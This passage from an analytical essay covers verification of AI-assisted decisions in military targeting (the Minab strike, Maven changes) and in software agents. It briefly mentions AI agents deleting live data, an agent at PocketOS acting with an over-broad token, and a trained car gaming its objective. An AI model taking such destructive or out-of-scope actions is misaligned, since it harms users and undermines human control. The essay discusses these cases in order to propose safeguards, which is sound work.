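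Critics also need new information. A critic who receives only the same file as everyone else can point out that its evidence is thin, as a good critic would have done in Belgrade, but can't discover that a building has become a school if the file doesn't mention the change. The review may also become a formality if the critic's objections rarely succeed.

### A last look before an irreversible step

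Unlike earlier checks, a final check can catch changes that happened after planning. Albergotti reports that reviewers normally look again at the target of an American strike in the last day or two beforehand. If they only confirm that the target matches its file, they repeat the earlier reviews, but if they look at the building itself, they may learn something new.

A final check must also come early enough to stop the strike, and the last messages before the Kunduz and Belgrade strikes left very little time. As a partial remedy, the 2022 plan proposed that safety reviews consider weapon features such as a pre-planned way to abort after launch.

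Software developers have the better option of making the step reversible. All three deletions of live data would have done less harm if the system had hidden the data for a week before erasing it. Nobody would have needed to recognise the mistake in advance. Delayed deletion uses extra storage, and it doesn't help when an agent sends an email or makes a payment, so those actions still need a check beforehand.

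### Limits on volume and permissions

Because the number of mistakes can grow faster than the number of targets, a command could limit its daily targets to what its reviewers can handle. How much it would lose by doing so depends on what the extra strikes achieve. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory", and that targeting software doesn't address whether more strikes bring success. The war in Iran was still going on in late November, although American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets.

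The last 12,000 strikes may still have been useful, and a cap could be dangerous if it left missile launchers intact. A sensible limit would apply to fixed buildings that pose no immediate threat, such as the one in Minab.

Another kind of limit would apply after a disaster. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Such a rule couldn't have saved the children in Minab, but it might have protected people near other targets with equally old records. Pausing the whole campaign would be hard to accept in the middle of a war. It would be less disruptive to pause only strikes on targets with the same fault, such as buildings whose entries nobody had updated for years.

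For software agents, permission limits are the easiest protection to add. At PocketOS, a token that could only manage domain names would have stopped the agent regardless of its assumptions about the volume. But an agent with few permissions makes frequent requests for help, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

### Central Command's changes and AI as a checker

In their July letter about Minab, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) also demanded a concrete plan to prevent another such strike. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command had tightened its procedures and, with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, had made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian.

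Central Command also added more public information to the process and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still can't correct the official databases, and some defense officials and outside experts worry that outdated intelligence could cause another deadly error.

These changes fit the failure at Minab well. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that some targeting experts favoured an automatic comparison with services like Google Maps, which showed the school. A program can make that comparison for every target on a list, which a small team cannot do.

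The program's value depends on how many false alarms it produces. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the program flags nine of them along with 5 per cent of the 990 correct ones. It raises about 59 flags, of which about 15 per cent mark real errors. An analyst who spent half an hour on each flag would need about 30 hours to find the nine errors. In the earlier example of alerts based on age alone, only about 1 per cent of the flags marked real errors. These rates are invented, and Central Command has not published the real ones.

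Central Command could measure them by planting known errors in a practice list and counting how many the software and the analysts find. That would also test for automation bias, which may get worse now that Maven looks for outdated intelligence. Analysts who take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is correct may stop doing checks that the program can't do, such as asking a local source.

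The software is also arriving as staff leave, and Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, presents it as their substitute. It can do some of the searching, but someone still has to resolve each conflict and be free to take a target off the list. Human approval does little if the approver lacks the time and information to refuse. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress at a September hearing that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI.

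### When checking becomes the main cost

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu make a similar argument about work in general. They say that AI is lowering the cost of execution much faster than the cost of human checking, so people's capacity to verify the work and take responsibility for it comes to limit what an economy can safely produce.

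Suppose a job costs $100 to do and $20 to check, so checking is a sixth of the total. If AI cuts the cost of doing the job to $1, checking becomes 95 per cent of the total, even though it still costs $20. A manager who wants to save money will now look for savings in checking.

Skipping a check can be rational for a company even when the check would prevent more damage than it costs. Suppose one job in 100 is wrong and does $5,000 of damage, and a $20 check always finds the error. Each check then prevents $50 of damage on average. But if the company pays for only a fifth of the damage, each check saves it $10, which is less than the check costs, so it stops checking. Catalini and colleagues expect this incentive to lead to too much unverified use of AI. The problem is extreme in military targeting, where the people who save time by skipping a check are seldom the ones who die. Crootof proposes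 ways to compensate civilians harmed by accidents in war, partly to give institutions a reason to prevent such accidents.

The argument is theoretical, and software can also reduce the work of checking. Lean did this for the execution of the Riemann proof, though experts still had to check the statement. Checking specifications may get easier as AI gets better at translating formal statements, but probably more slowly in fields where the truth isn't written down.

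Trained people may be the hardest part to supply. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Officials from 14 parts of the department also told the inspector general that they struggled to hire qualified staff for the civilian-harm programme.

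### Why execution still needs checking

Execution is often reliable because people keep checking it. In the allocation model, *e* is the failure rate without any checks, but an organisation usually observes the rate that remains after years of inspections and maintenance. If managers mistake that low rate for *e* and move all the checking effort elsewhere, the old failures will return.

In many systems, specification errors are not yet the main cause of failure. Software agents still fail at ordinary tasks, and equipment failures contributed to the Kunduz strike. Under the model, much of the effort for systems like these should go to execution.

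Checking execution can also reveal that the specification was wrong. A crew that looks for its target may see a playground, and an engineer who watches a trained car may notice that it never joins the motorway. A suspiciously easy proof can reveal that the theorem was stated wrongly. An organisation loses these benefits if it treats execution as solved and stops looking at the results.

Limiting capability makes sense when nobody can verify the objective well enough, since a flawed goal may do harm only when a system optimises it strongly. Developers can stop training early, restrict how widely a system searches, or block it from taking irreversible actions. These limits all reduce performance somewhat, and a company may be reluctant to keep them if its rivals don't accept the same ones.

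The same reasoning doesn't favour less accurate weapons, because their misses land somewhere else and commanders may fire more of them. A military could usefully limit which targets it may attack without first checking what is there now.
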